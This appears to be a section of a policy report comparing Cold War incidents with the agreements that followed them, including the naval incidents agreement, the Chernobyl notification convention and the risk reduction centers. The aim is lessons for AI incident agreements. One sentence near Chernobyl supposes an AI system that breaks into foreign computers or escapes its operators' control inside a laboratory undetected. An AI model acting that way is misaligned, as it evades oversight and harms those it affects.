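Treaty records establish the last two dates. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* shows that the agreement was signed and took effect on the same day, and the department's 1973 record shows the same for the protocol.

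Sources differ on the dates of the earlier steps. The Federation of American Scientists dates the American proposal to March 1968, but Winkler gives an exact day in April. The Federation also dates the first round of talks to 1 October 1971, which is probably wrong. Winkler writes that the American delegation visited Leningrad on the weekend of 16 October, during the talks, and Moss places the round in the week when the two governments announced Nixon's visit to Moscow. They announced it on 12 October, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XIV, Soviet Union* (2006).

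The Federation dates the second round to 17 May 1972, which is more likely the day it ended. According to Smith's *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, each round lasted nine days. A round that began on the 17th would still have been under way in Washington when John Warner, the chief American negotiator, signed the agreement with Gorshkov in Moscow.

The eighteen days of talks were a small part of the process. When the Soviet Union agreed to talks, it suggested meeting in early 1971, but this time the Americans were slow. On 19 February Nixon ordered a study of the issues, and the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) set a deadline of 8 March. He issued his decision in late May, and the delegations first met in October. Smith attributes the speed of the talks themselves to naval staffs running them as a practical discussion, away from political attention.

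### Why Moscow waited

Moscow did not reply to the American proposal of April 1968, even after a Soviet plane crashed near the carrier USS Essex a month later. On 10 November 1970, Georgi Korniyenko, a Soviet foreign ministry official, told the American chargé d'affaires, Boris Klosson, that the "competent organs" were now ready to talk.

The evening before, the British carrier HMS Ark Royal had collided with a Soviet destroyer that was shadowing it off Crete. Two Soviet sailors died, according to CVCE's *Collision between a Russian Kotlin destroyer and the British aircraft carrier*. Given the timing, the collision could be read as the crisis that changed Soviet minds, and Klosson suggested to Washington that it might have played a part.

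Winkler rejects the idea because no government bureaucracy reacts so quickly. His argument is persuasive, because Korniyenko was presenting an official decision that the navy and the foreign ministry would both have had to approve. Winkler also cites a State Department record of a conversation on 27 August 1970 with Igor Bubnov, apparently a Soviet diplomat, as a source for the history of the American proposal. The two governments were therefore probably discussing the subject again some ten weeks before the collision.

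British experience also suggests that the collision had little effect on its own. A minister told Parliament on 19 November that it was the only collision between British and Soviet naval ships in ten years (Hansard, 1970). The Soviet armed forces' newspaper, *Red Star*, blamed the British ship (The Press, *Moscow Blames Ark Royal*, 1970), while Britain blamed the Soviet captain. If two deaths had been enough to persuade Moscow that it needed rules, it would probably have sought them with Britain, but the two countries did not sign their own agreement until 1986 (European Leadership Network, *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*). The collision may have made Soviet officers take the talks more seriously once they began, but it probably did not lead Moscow to accept them.

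Klosson's other theory concerned an American general, Edward Scherrer, whose small plane had strayed from Turkey into Soviet Armenia in bad weather on 21 October 1970. The Soviet authorities detained him and his companions, which hurt relations, and announced on 9 November that they would release the group the next day. Klosson thought Moscow might have wanted to repair the damage with a friendly gesture involving the armed forces. Winkler accepts that the affair gave Moscow a convenient moment to say yes, but not that it was the reason.

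He thinks the reasons had been building up for longer. One was the youth of the Soviet captains. At a reception in October 1971, a senior Soviet officer told Captain Robert Congdon, a member of the American delegation, that the navy had promoted men in their early thirties to command its new missile ships because they understood the weapons, but worried that some of them lacked maturity and ship-handling skill. A review of Winkler's book in the Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs (2019) emphasizes the same fear. The evidence is weak because Congdon was paraphrasing the conversation from memory about twenty years later, and the Soviet officer may have said what he thought an American delegate wanted to hear.

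The Soviet Union also had more merchant ships to lose. The fleet's capacity had grown from about two million tons at the end of the Second World War to more than thirteen million by the early 1970s, and Western navies could threaten it. Gorshkov complained that American planes intimidated Soviet cargo ships. The 1973 protocol supports this explanation, because it extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships within a year of the original agreement.

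Winkler's other possible explanations involve status. The navy ranked low in the Soviet military, and the agreement made it the only service with its own formal relationship with its American counterpart. The Soviet Union would also gain status, because the US Navy would have to treat the weaker Soviet fleet as an equal. In the same volume, Mary Glantz finds signs that the navy's standing was rising at home. The General Staff's closed journal printed 37 articles on purely naval subjects in roughly the eight years after 1972, more than in the previous fourteen years.

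These reasons suggest that Moscow had more to gain from rules as its fleet grew. In the 1960s, harassment was an easy way for a weaker navy to get attention. By 1970, the Soviet Union had more valuable ships at sea under inexperienced captains, and it could get recognition through an agreement. But Winkler relies heavily on American participants and documents to explain a Soviet decision, so his ranking of the motives is informed guesswork.

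### What the rules require

The agreement's provisions, as summarized by the Federation of American Scientists, address most of the practices that had caused trouble.

| Practice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Shouldering, or cutting through a group of ships | Captains must take steps to avoid collision, keep out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in areas of heavy traffic |
| Trailing a ship to gather intelligence | The watching ship must keep a safe distance, so that it does not embarrass or endanger the ship under surveillance |
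| Aiming weapons, firing flares, blinding with searchlights | Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges |
| Buzzing | Pilots must approach with the greatest caution, and may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them |
| Leaving the other side to guess | Ships must signal their manoeuvres with accepted international signals and warn others when submarines are exercising nearby |

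The signals matter because the two crews do not share a language. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) says they can use the ordinary international rules for preventing collisions, the International Code of Signals, or special signals that the two navies have agreed on. For example, a Soviet destroyer may follow and photograph an American carrier, but when the carrier signals that she is about to launch aircraft, and so cannot easily turn, the destroyer must avoid hindering the launch. Britain said that night flying had limited the Ark Royal's ability to manoeuvre in this way.

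Each government also gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of planned actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The governments exchange information about incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and the navies review the year's incidents at an annual meeting. In 1967 the State Department had protested to the Soviet embassy while politicians discussed opening fire. After 1972 naval officers could discuss a similar collision with their counterparts, who also knew how ships behave.

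Reviews of this kind depend partly on personal relations. The first, in Washington in May 1973, led to the protocol on non-military ships. It also involved an embarrassing episode of lost luggage, which Winkler (2016) recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie*. When the American admiral, Weinel, flew to Moscow a year later, he noticed his hosts checking their watches. His bags arrived in just over four minutes, and Admiral Alekseyev proudly told him he could collect them.

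The agreement's most important omission is a fixed minimum distance between ships and aircraft. The Soviet side wanted such limits, and the Americans refused. US naval intelligence argued that limits would hurt the Americans more, because Soviet agents could inspect American ships during their many open port visits, whereas Soviet ships were much harder to see up close. The American delegation also worried about setting a precedent for wider negotiations on the law of the sea. Moscow gave way on the understanding that it could raise the matter again, and did so at later reviews. Captains therefore have to judge what counts as a safe distance. This lets them adjust to weather and traffic, but it makes a breach harder to prove than it would be with a fixed limit that both sides could check by radar.

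### Whether incidents became rarer

American officials believed that the agreement worked. John Lehman, the Secretary of the Navy and a critic of the Soviet Union, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Winkler also concludes that there were fewer serious incidents after 1972. Neither gives yearly counts, and reliable ones would be hard to assemble. *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart's review of Winkler's 2017 book, notes that the book lists some 250 adversarial encounters, but such a list can include only recorded encounters. Another study counted 1,276 accidents among the world's major navies between 1945 and 1988, but warns that secrecy kept many Soviet accidents out of the count.

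Even reliable evidence that incidents declined would not prove that the rules caused the decline. American involvement in Vietnam was ending and US-Soviet relations were improving, and either change could have made encounters less hostile.

Better evidence comes from a time when relations were bad. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, Soviet ships interfered with the American salvage effort. They stopped after the Americans complained, which Winkler takes as a sign that the Soviet navy respected its obligations. At the next annual review, in May 1984, the Soviet delegation discussed its conduct openly, and the American admiral Ronald Kurth recalled that it did everything possible to save the agreement. The episode shows officers using the rules when their governments were barely cooperating, but one episode cannot show how often the rules prevented a collision.

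The agreement applies on and over the high seas, so it did little to protect the American ships that Soviet vessels bumped in 1988 in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. It has not stopped dangerous flying either. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. Moss thinks fixed distances for aircraft may now be worth adopting, since instruments can measure them easily and an American commander who believes an attack is coming is obliged to defend his ship.

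The two navies were still holding consultations in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019), and the agreement remained in place at the end of 2023. But Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, contrasts the silence about the anniversary in 2022, when Russia had just invaded Ukraine, with the ceremony both delegations attended ten years earlier. The agreement also served as a model. Ten other NATO members signed versions with the Soviet Union, Turkey later signed one with Russia, and the United States and China made a looser maritime agreement in 1998.

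### Shared fear, self-interest and détente

The usual explanation for the agreement is that neither side wanted an accident to turn into a war. Rear Admiral Robert Hilton, writing about the agreement in the 1980s, argued that neither country wanted to lose valuable ships through a careless officer, or to see an incident grow into a confrontation between governments. Winkler calls this the obvious motive and supports it by noting that the Soviet Union had by then caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons.

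Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more sceptical. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, he used American records of the negotiations to argue that both governments cared mostly about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims. In his view, the agreement did not ease tension and only changed the form of their confrontation.

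Declassified White House papers support what he says about the American side. The study Nixon ordered in February 1971 was to pay particular attention to military and intelligence factors. After the first round of talks, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a National Security Council aide, wanted another study to ensure that the American position would protect "our operational and intelligence interests" (*NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, 1971). By then the delegations had a provisional text that met all the major American objectives, partly because the Soviet side had agreed to postpone the question of aircraft flying near other aircraft. Kissinger then asked officials to weigh the risks of a second round at which Moscow would expect something in return (*National Security Study Memorandum 140*, 1971). Smith adds that the agreement set no rules for submarines because the United States insisted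 on leaving them out.

So the Americans were worried enough about collisions to propose talks, but not enough to accept fixed distances or limits on their submarines. The Soviet side wanted fixed distances but signed without them, which suggests that it cared more about reaching an agreement than about getting those terms. American records are a poor source for the Soviet reasons. Zhang's account can also be reconciled with shared fear, because a navy that intends to keep spying at close range has a strong reason to want rules that prevent collisions. The purpose of a CBM is roughly to change the form of a confrontation so that fewer ships collide.

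Détente, the easing of superpower tensions in the early 1970s, explains the timing of the signing better than either motive. The naval talks had a deadline because Nixon was due in Moscow for a summit, where he and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed nearly a dozen agreements, including the first limits on strategic weapons. Governments that want a successful summit have a reason to complete a modest agreement that is almost finished. But détente cannot explain why Johnson proposed the talks in 1968, before it had properly begun, or why the two navies kept the agreement going after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended détente.

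### Whether the collisions amounted to a crisis

The agreement is hard to classify as a product of either crisis or calm. The Walker collisions drew attention as a focusing event does, and they probably helped bring about the American proposal. But Birkland's two-year limit for an event's effects would have run out in May 1969, when Moscow had not yet replied. Later incidents kept attention on the problem, but none was an obvious turning point. If "crisis" means a confrontation that could plausibly have led to war within days, the agreement came without one, so the strong claim that rivals need a crisis is false.

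Counting years of collisions as one slow crisis could save the claim that confidence-building measures need a crisis first, but it would weaken the claim a great deal, because rivals that operate close together will nearly always have a record of minor incidents. It also would not explain why these incidents led to rules in 1972 and not in 1962, when Zumwalt was already playing chicken in the Baltic. The incidents supplied the content of the agreement, since after enough of them both navies knew which manoeuvres were dangerous and could write a rule against each. Its date depended instead on a larger Soviet fleet and a planned summit.

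Minor AI incidents may not lead to rules in the same way, because the two navies already had much in common. They followed the same international rules for avoiding collisions, and an officer on either side could tell when another captain had broken them. Each government also knew almost at once that a collision had happened and whose ships were involved, even when it lied about the cause.

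## Accidents, war scares and shootings that were followed by agreements

Governments signed agreements on related subjects after at least five other frightening events of the Cold War era. American bombers crashed with nuclear weapons on board, a Soviet reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, tension between the superpowers became dangerous in autumn 1983, a Soviet sentry shot an American officer, and an Indian army exercise looked to Pakistan like preparation for an invasion. The agreements usually came years later, and in most cases somebody had suggested them before the event. Only the Chernobyl explosion clearly produced the agreement that followed it.

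### Bomber crashes and the 1971 accidents agreement

In January 1966 an American B-52 bomber collided with a tanker plane over Palomares in Spain, and in January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. Both B-52s were carrying nuclear bombs, as Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013) recounts. Neither crash set off a nuclear explosion, but both scattered plutonium. According to the National Security Archive, crews of older bombers kept the nuclear material separate until they armed the bomb, but newer bombs had it sealed inside, which made them ready for use and increased the risk of contamination.

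On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side that owned the weapon would try to make it harmless. They also promised to tell each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and to give notice of missile launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. They would send urgent messages over the hotline.

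Before either crash, the American paper of December 1962 had already warned that a government might mistake an accident for an attack. The official history in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* traces the agreement to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and does not mention Palomares or Thule. According to that history, early side discussions at SALT showed that both governments were worried about accidental war. The delegations set up one working group on nuclear incidents and another on improving the hotline, and both groups had drafts ready by summer 1971.

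The agreement's text fits the Thule accident better than the one at Palomares. The Palomares crash left plutonium on Spanish farmland, but it was unlikely to make either superpower expect an attack, so it might not have triggered the duty to notify. The base at Thule had a radar that watched for Soviet missiles, so a nuclear explosion there could have looked like the start of a war, and the clause on interference with warning systems would cover such a case. The two crashes may well have helped persuade officials that accidents deserved their own clause. But SALT gave the two governments a place to negotiate one, and it explains the agreement's date much better than accidents three and five years earlier.

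Ruhl's proposal for AI borrows from both this agreement and the hotline. Washington and Beijing would sign an AI Incidents Measures Agreement, which would require notice of new military systems that use AI, much as the earlier agreement required notice of missile launches.

### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

The accident at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine began at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. By then other countries had lost more than two days in which they could have checked milk and vegetables or told people to stay indoors. Malone, in *The Chernobyl Accident*, notes that the world did not learn the exact sequence of events for months.

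Governments had been trying to prepare for such an accident for two decades, mostly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) describes how governments worked on an emergency assistance agreement in the mid-1960s but gave it up as unattainable. Four Nordic countries had signed a regional one in 1963. Elsewhere, governments generally regarded the safety of a power plant as a domestic matter. Binding international safety rules had long covered ships and aircraft because, unlike reactors, they cross borders.

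Interest revived after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the IAEA to bring governments together to draft a convention on nuclear safety and emergency assistance. The members expected a binding text to take a long time, so they settled first for voluntary guidelines, which they might later turn into a treaty. The guidelines on assistance came out in January 1984 and those on notification a year later.

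The second set, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), shows how much of the work was finished before Chernobyl. Experts and observers from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, took part in the meetings. The guidelines recommended that a state report an event if radioactive material had crossed or might cross a border and the release could matter for radiological safety. The 1986 convention has nearly the same test. As a practical trigger, the guidelines suggested that a government notify its neighbour at once if the area covered by a plant's emergency plan extended over the border. They also called for contact points staffed day and night, frequent tests of the lines, and an agreed list of facts to send, such as the time of the accident, the nature of the release and the weather.

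But the guidelines were only suggestions for arrangements that neighbouring states might choose to make, and the Soviet government had no legal duty under them to tell Sweden anything. It kept quiet for more than two days, although Soviet experts had helped to discuss what a government should report.

The negotiations moved fast after the accident. By 20 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was calling for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy. The IAEA's governing board took a decision on the matter the next day, and government experts then met to work on two draft conventions. The IAEA's collection of the negotiating documents includes both sets of guidelines alongside the drafts. The member states adopted the conventions at a special session on 24–26 September 1986, five months after the accident. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*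 (1986) took effect on 27 October, and the convention on assistance took effect in February 1987.

Under the notification convention, a state that has such an accident must promptly tell the countries it may affect, either directly or through the IAEA. *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety* (Flakus and Johnson, 1998) says the duty covers civilian and other facilities under the state's control when a release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety abroad. For example, if a damaged reactor is releasing radiation near a border, the state must warn its neighbour even if it is still trying to find out what went wrong. It must also send information on the release and the weather so that the neighbour can predict where the fallout will land. The convention on assistance requires states to cooperate in arranging help.

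The case that Chernobyl caused the conventions is strong, mainly because the accident can be compared with Three Mile Island. Both accidents led the IAEA to discuss the same two subjects. After Three Mile Island, which did little harm outside the plant and none abroad, its members took almost five years to produce the first voluntary guidelines. After Chernobyl, they adopted two binding conventions in five months. In the IAEA's account, lawyers also say directly that the accident's effects across borders changed governments' minds about whether reactor safety was a national matter.

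The main alternative explanation is that Gorbachev, who had been in power for little more than a year and wanted better relations with the West, might have agreed to notification without a disaster. But nothing suggests that the IAEA's members were about to turn the guidelines into a treaty in 1986, and the accident gave Moscow an urgent reason to repair its reputation. Other governments also had reason to hurry, because many of them relied on nuclear power or planned to, and they needed to reassure frightened voters. The content of the notification convention already existed in outline, but Chernobyl made governments willing to bind themselves to it quickly.

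Governments took much longer to accept more demanding obligations. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which sets international safety benchmarks for nuclear plants, dates from 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident. Running reactors more safely can cost money every year, whereas a duty to notify others requires little of a government until it has a disaster to report.

The notification convention also relies on the state that has the accident to decide whether a release could matter abroad, and that state may have the most to hide. *Chernobyl*, a note in the Michigan Journal of International Law, recommended extending the convention to all nuclear incidents, because a lesser failure at one plant can warn the operators of similar plants. The convention also doesn't require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would do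 so voluntarily, so notification of a crash like the one at Palomares would still depend on their goodwill.

Even so, the convention has lasted. It has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The IAEA runs a centre that receives notifications day and night, and since 1989 it has kept a manual on how governments should carry out their duties.

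Strictly speaking, the convention is not a CBM, because governments wrote it to limit the harm from radiation, not to prevent a war between rivals. It is still the closest precedent for AI in one respect, because governments that distrusted each other accepted a duty to report future accidents after a civilian technology failed in one country and harmed people in others. The comparison is weaker on detection. Sweden could find radioactive dust without Moscow's help, so a government that hid a large release could expect to be caught. A failed AI system might leave evidence abroad, for example if it broke into foreign computers, but one that escaped its operators' control inside a single laboratory might leave none.

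### The tensions of 1983 and the risk reduction centers

Before the most dangerous months of 1983, two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, were already proposing joint centres to prevent a nuclear crisis. The U.S. Department of State's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* dates their idea of "crisis control centers" in Washington and Moscow to 1982. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, describe an interim report from the senators' working group in 1983. The centres' staff would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident, discuss each side's nuclear doctrine, and keep in touch if terrorists obtained a weapon.

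Several months after the report, three events increased the danger. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner. On 26 September Stanislav Petrov handled the false alarm. In November Soviet intelligence misread Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons, as a possible cover for a real attack, and Soviet forces raised their readiness.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that these crises gave the proposal new momentum and led Nunn and Warner to sponsor a 1984 Senate resolution urging President Ronald Reagan to negotiate the creation of the centres. They also quote the diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, a Soviet Communist Party official who later became Gorbachev's chief foreign policy adviser. After the airliner's destruction, Chernyaev wrote that a nervous breakdown in either superpower's leader could destroy the world within minutes. Gottemoeller and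 Zhukov suggest that his fear may have contributed to Soviet policy.

This is a reasonable guess, but one official's diary entry is weak evidence for a decision his government made four years later. The American half of the argument also has a gap. The Senate could fully react only to the downing of the airliner, because Petrov's alarm was secret and American officials did not yet understand how seriously Moscow had taken Able Archer. The senators had also made their proposal before any of the three events.

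The later steps depended on meetings between leaders. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to explore the idea at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985. The Federation of American Scientists lists two expert meetings in 1986, a decision at the Reykjavik summit that October to begin formal negotiations, and two rounds of talks in 1987. The two sides signed on 15 September 1987. In a statement, the White House credited the Geneva summit and the two senators (Reagan Library 1987).

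The agreement they signed was narrower than the senators had wanted. The centres send the notifications that other agreements require, such as notice of a missile launch, and leave doctrine and crisis management to other channels. Some American commentators suspected Reagan's officials of shrinking the plan to keep Congress out of the talks. Gottemoeller and Zhukov instead cite CIA reports that the American delegation proposed several wider roles, including notices of military exercises, and that the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

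A channel set up for a narrow purpose has proved useful for others. On 11 September 2001, with the military link in the Pentagon down, the State Department used its centre to tell Moscow that American forces had gone on alert because of the terrorist attacks and that the alert was not directed at Russia. Since 2013 the two countries have also used the centres for notices about cyber incidents. The centres could take on these uses because staff already tested the line every two hours and someone at each end could translate messages and pass them on.

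The tensions of 1983 probably helped keep the proposal alive in Washington, but Gorbachev's willingness to negotiate, rather than those tensions, explains why the agreement came in 1987.

### The shooting of Major Nicholson

Under a 1947 agreement, the American and Soviet armies each kept a small liaison mission in the other's part of Germany. Mission members openly toured the area to collect intelligence, and confrontations were common. On 24 March 1985, two weeks after Gorbachev became Soviet leader, a Soviet sentry shot Major Arthur Nicholson, an unarmed member of the American mission who was observing a tank range in East Germany. Military Times' *Officer remembered 30 years after Cold War killing* (2015) recounts that the Soviet soldiers let him bleed to death.

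The Soviet government called Nicholson an unknown intruder who had ignored the sentry's warnings. The US government replied, in a statement archived by The American Presidency Project, that he had been following procedures both sides had accepted for many years.

Within a week of the shooting, on the weekend of Nicholson's funeral, Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet ambassador still agreed that the army commanders in Europe would meet to prevent further incidents, according to NZPA's *Shooting leads to talks*. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985) reported a meeting of senior officers on 12 April. The Soviet command later forbade its troops to use force against liaison mission members, but Soviet soldiers opened fire again in 1987.

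The later formal agreement has a much weaker connection to the shooting. On 12 June 1989 the heads of the two armed forces signed the Dangerous Military Activities agreement in Moscow. The Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd* lists its four subjects: accidental or emergency entry into the other side's territory, dangerous use of lasers, interference with command networks, and disruption of operations in "special caution areas", where both sides' forces were close together. None of these deals with liaison officers. Nicholson had not strayed across a border by accident, and the sentry shot him with an ordinary weapon.

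The clearest model for the agreement was the set of rules the two navies had made in 1972. Relations between the superpowers were also much warmer by 1989, which made it easier to extend such rules to armies and air forces. If the shooting influenced the agreement, it may have done so by affecting who negotiated it. According to *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, officers headed the negotiations for the first time, and the talks after Nicholson's death had given senior officers some practice in dealing with each other directly. But four years of better relations could also explain why officers headed the negotiations.

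The agreement also had less effect than its contents suggest. The Moscow Times' *Preventing War Step by Step* (2015) finds no evidence that the two sides ever created a special caution area before the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The order Soviet commanders gave their soldiers after the shooting was less impressive than a treaty, but it addressed the problem more directly.

### Brasstacks and the agreements between India and Pakistan

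From November 1986 to January 1987 the Indian army held an exercise called Brasstacks, which involved more than half a million men according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Brasstacks Crisis* (2022). Pakistan feared that the exercise was cover for an attack, possibly on its nuclear facilities. On 31 December 1988 the two countries signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The Week's *How massive Army exercise led to India-Pak nuclear non-aggression treaty* (2020) presents the agreement as a result of the crisis.

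The dates make this hard to believe. Pakistan had worried about an attack on its nuclear sites since June 1981, when Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) describes several years of intelligence warnings and threats. At an IAEA meeting in Vienna in 1983, the head of Pakistan's nuclear programme told his Indian counterpart that if India struck the sites near Islamabad, Pakistan would strike those near Mumbai. On 17 December 1985, almost a year before Brasstacks began, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Zia-ul-Haq publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

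The agreement made that promise legally binding. After two rounds of talks, delegates had a common draft with only minor differences left. Mehmood cites a press conference by India's foreign secretary on 28 December 1986, which suggests that much of the text existed before the crisis peaked in January. The main remaining dispute was over Pakistan's wish for regular contacts on how the agreement was working. India feared that these could lead to inspections, and Pakistan dropped the idea in 1988. The United States had also been encouraging both governments since before Brasstacks, because it wanted them to cooperate against the Soviet presence in Afghanistan and to limit their nuclear programmes.

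The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* is more careful than The Week, saying only that Brasstacks could have added political momentum. That seems about right, although Pakistan's change of leader may have mattered more. Zia died in August 1988, and Benazir Bhutto signed the agreement with Gandhi at their first summit, a month after she took office. The two countries have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, including during later crises.

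Two accords that India and Pakistan signed on 6 April 1991 more plausibly reflect a lesson of Brasstacks. One requires advance notice of military exercises near the border, and the other prohibits airspace violations. Krepon gives the threshold for notice as ten thousand troops, one-fiftieth the size of Brasstacks. If the rule had existed in 1986, Pakistan would at least have known beforehand what India intended to do.

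But the two governments took four years after Brasstacks to write this rule, and did so only after a second scare. In the spring of 1990, violence in Kashmir raised fears of war, and Washington sent a senior mission to both capitals in May. Krepon places their first steps after this scare, and Newbill (1998), in *English Media Commentary in India and Pakistan on Confidence-Building Measures, 1990–1997*, adds that they acted at American urging. Brasstacks had shown what kind of rule they needed, but they seem to have signed it because of the second crisis and American pressure. The naval rules of 1972 came about in a similar way.

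### How long the agreements took

The table adds the hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement to the five cases. Intervals run from the event, or the end of a crisis, to the signing or adoption of the measure, and are rounded to the nearest month.

| Event | Earlier proposal? | Measure | Months between | Evidence that the event caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, ended 28 October 1962 | Yes, from both governments | Hotline, 20 June 1963 | 8 | Fairly strong |
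| Palomares, 17 January 1966, and Thule, 21 January 1968 | In outline, in 1962 | Accidents Measures Agreement, 30 September 1971 | 68 and 44 | Weak |
| USS Walker collisions, 10–11 May 1967 | No formal one | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 25 May 1972 | 60 | Moderate for the American proposal, weak for the signing |
| Tensions of autumn 1983, from 1 September | Yes, in 1982 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 15 September 1987 | 48 | Weak |
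| Shooting of Major Nicholson, 24 March 1985 | Only similar rules for navies | Dangerous Military Activities agreement, 12 June 1989 | 51 | Weak |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Yes, voluntary guidelines | Notification and assistance conventions, 26 September 1986 | 5 | Strong |
| Brasstacks, ended January 1987 | Yes, a public promise in 1985 | India-Pakistan non-attack agreement, 31 December 1988 | 23 | Weak |
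| Brasstacks, and the scare of spring 1990 | Unclear | India-Pakistan accords on exercises and airspace, 6 April 1991 | 50 and 11 | Moderate, and better for 1990 |

The lags between event and agreement range from five months to more than five and a half years. If frightening events reliably produced agreements by themselves, the lags would probably be shorter and more alike. Most are long enough that other developments in between, including new leaders, summits and further scares, could also help explain the agreement.

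A scare that came years before an agreement is weak evidence that it led to the agreement, because there would probably have been one in that time anyway. Suppose that two rivals have a serious scare on average once every three years, at random times. This is a reasonable guess for the superpowers, since the table has six American-Soviet events between 1962 and 1985 and leaves out others, such as their confrontation during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. If the rivals then sign an agreement that has nothing to do with any scare, the chance that at least one scare happened in the previous *t* months is 1 − e^(−*t*/36), which is 74% for 48 months.

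The hotline agreement came eight months after the crisis, and the chance of an unrelated agreement arriving that soon after a crisis is 20%. This is low enough to suggest a link, but it is weaker evidence than Moscow's change of position after the crisis. The timing is stronger evidence for Chernobyl because serious reactor accidents were rarer. If the average gap between accidents was seven years, as between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the chance of an unrelated convention arriving within five months of one is about 6%.

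Short lags can also mislead. Under Birkland's two-year limit, the India-Pakistan agreement of 1988 would count as an effect of Brasstacks, although the leaders had announced its main promise before Brasstacks. Dates can rule out some explanations, but finding the cause requires knowing who had proposed what before the event and what changed afterwards.

A ready proposal seems to help, but not to be enough. The hotline and the Chernobyl conventions were agreed quickly partly because diplomats had already worked on the ideas behind them. But Nunn and Warner had a detailed proposal before September 1983, and an agreement still took four years. In 1963 and 1986, both superpowers wanted an agreement soon after the event, and in 1986 the government responsible for the accident was among those asking for one. In the winter of 1983–84, the Soviet leadership was ill, suspicious of Reagan and barely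 negotiating with him, so even a good proposal had to wait until a Soviet leader wanted to sign it.

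## Crises and near-misses that led to no working measure

Several frightening events led to no working agreement. One was a Soviet false alarm that almost nobody heard about for more than a decade. After other accidents, the country responsible fixed the problem itself and saw no need for a treaty. The United States and Russia signed an agreement for a joint warning centre but never opened it. After a fatal collision in 2001, the United States and China mostly argued about who was to blame. These cases show that a crisis is not sufficient to produce a confidence-building measure. They also help explain why the hotline and the Chernobyl conventions came so quickly.

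### False alarms kept secret or handled at home

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* explains that Stanislav Petrov judged the alarm false because a real attack would almost certainly have been much larger. His decision exposed problems in the warning system and embarrassed his superiors, who denied him promotion. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, the story stayed inside the Soviet military until the late 1990s.

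The alarm could not have led to an agreement in the 1980s because American officials did not know about it, and the Soviet officers who did had good reason to keep quiet. The story came out only after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

The danger may also have been smaller than most accounts suggest. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russia's nuclear forces, says in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) that the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory before launching. If that was also the procedure in 1983, Petrov's superiors would have had further chances to catch the mistake.

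The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were never fully secret. On 9 November 1979, software put a simulated Soviet attack on the live screens of NORAD, the American-Canadian command that watches for missiles. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) recounts that newspapers carried the story within days.

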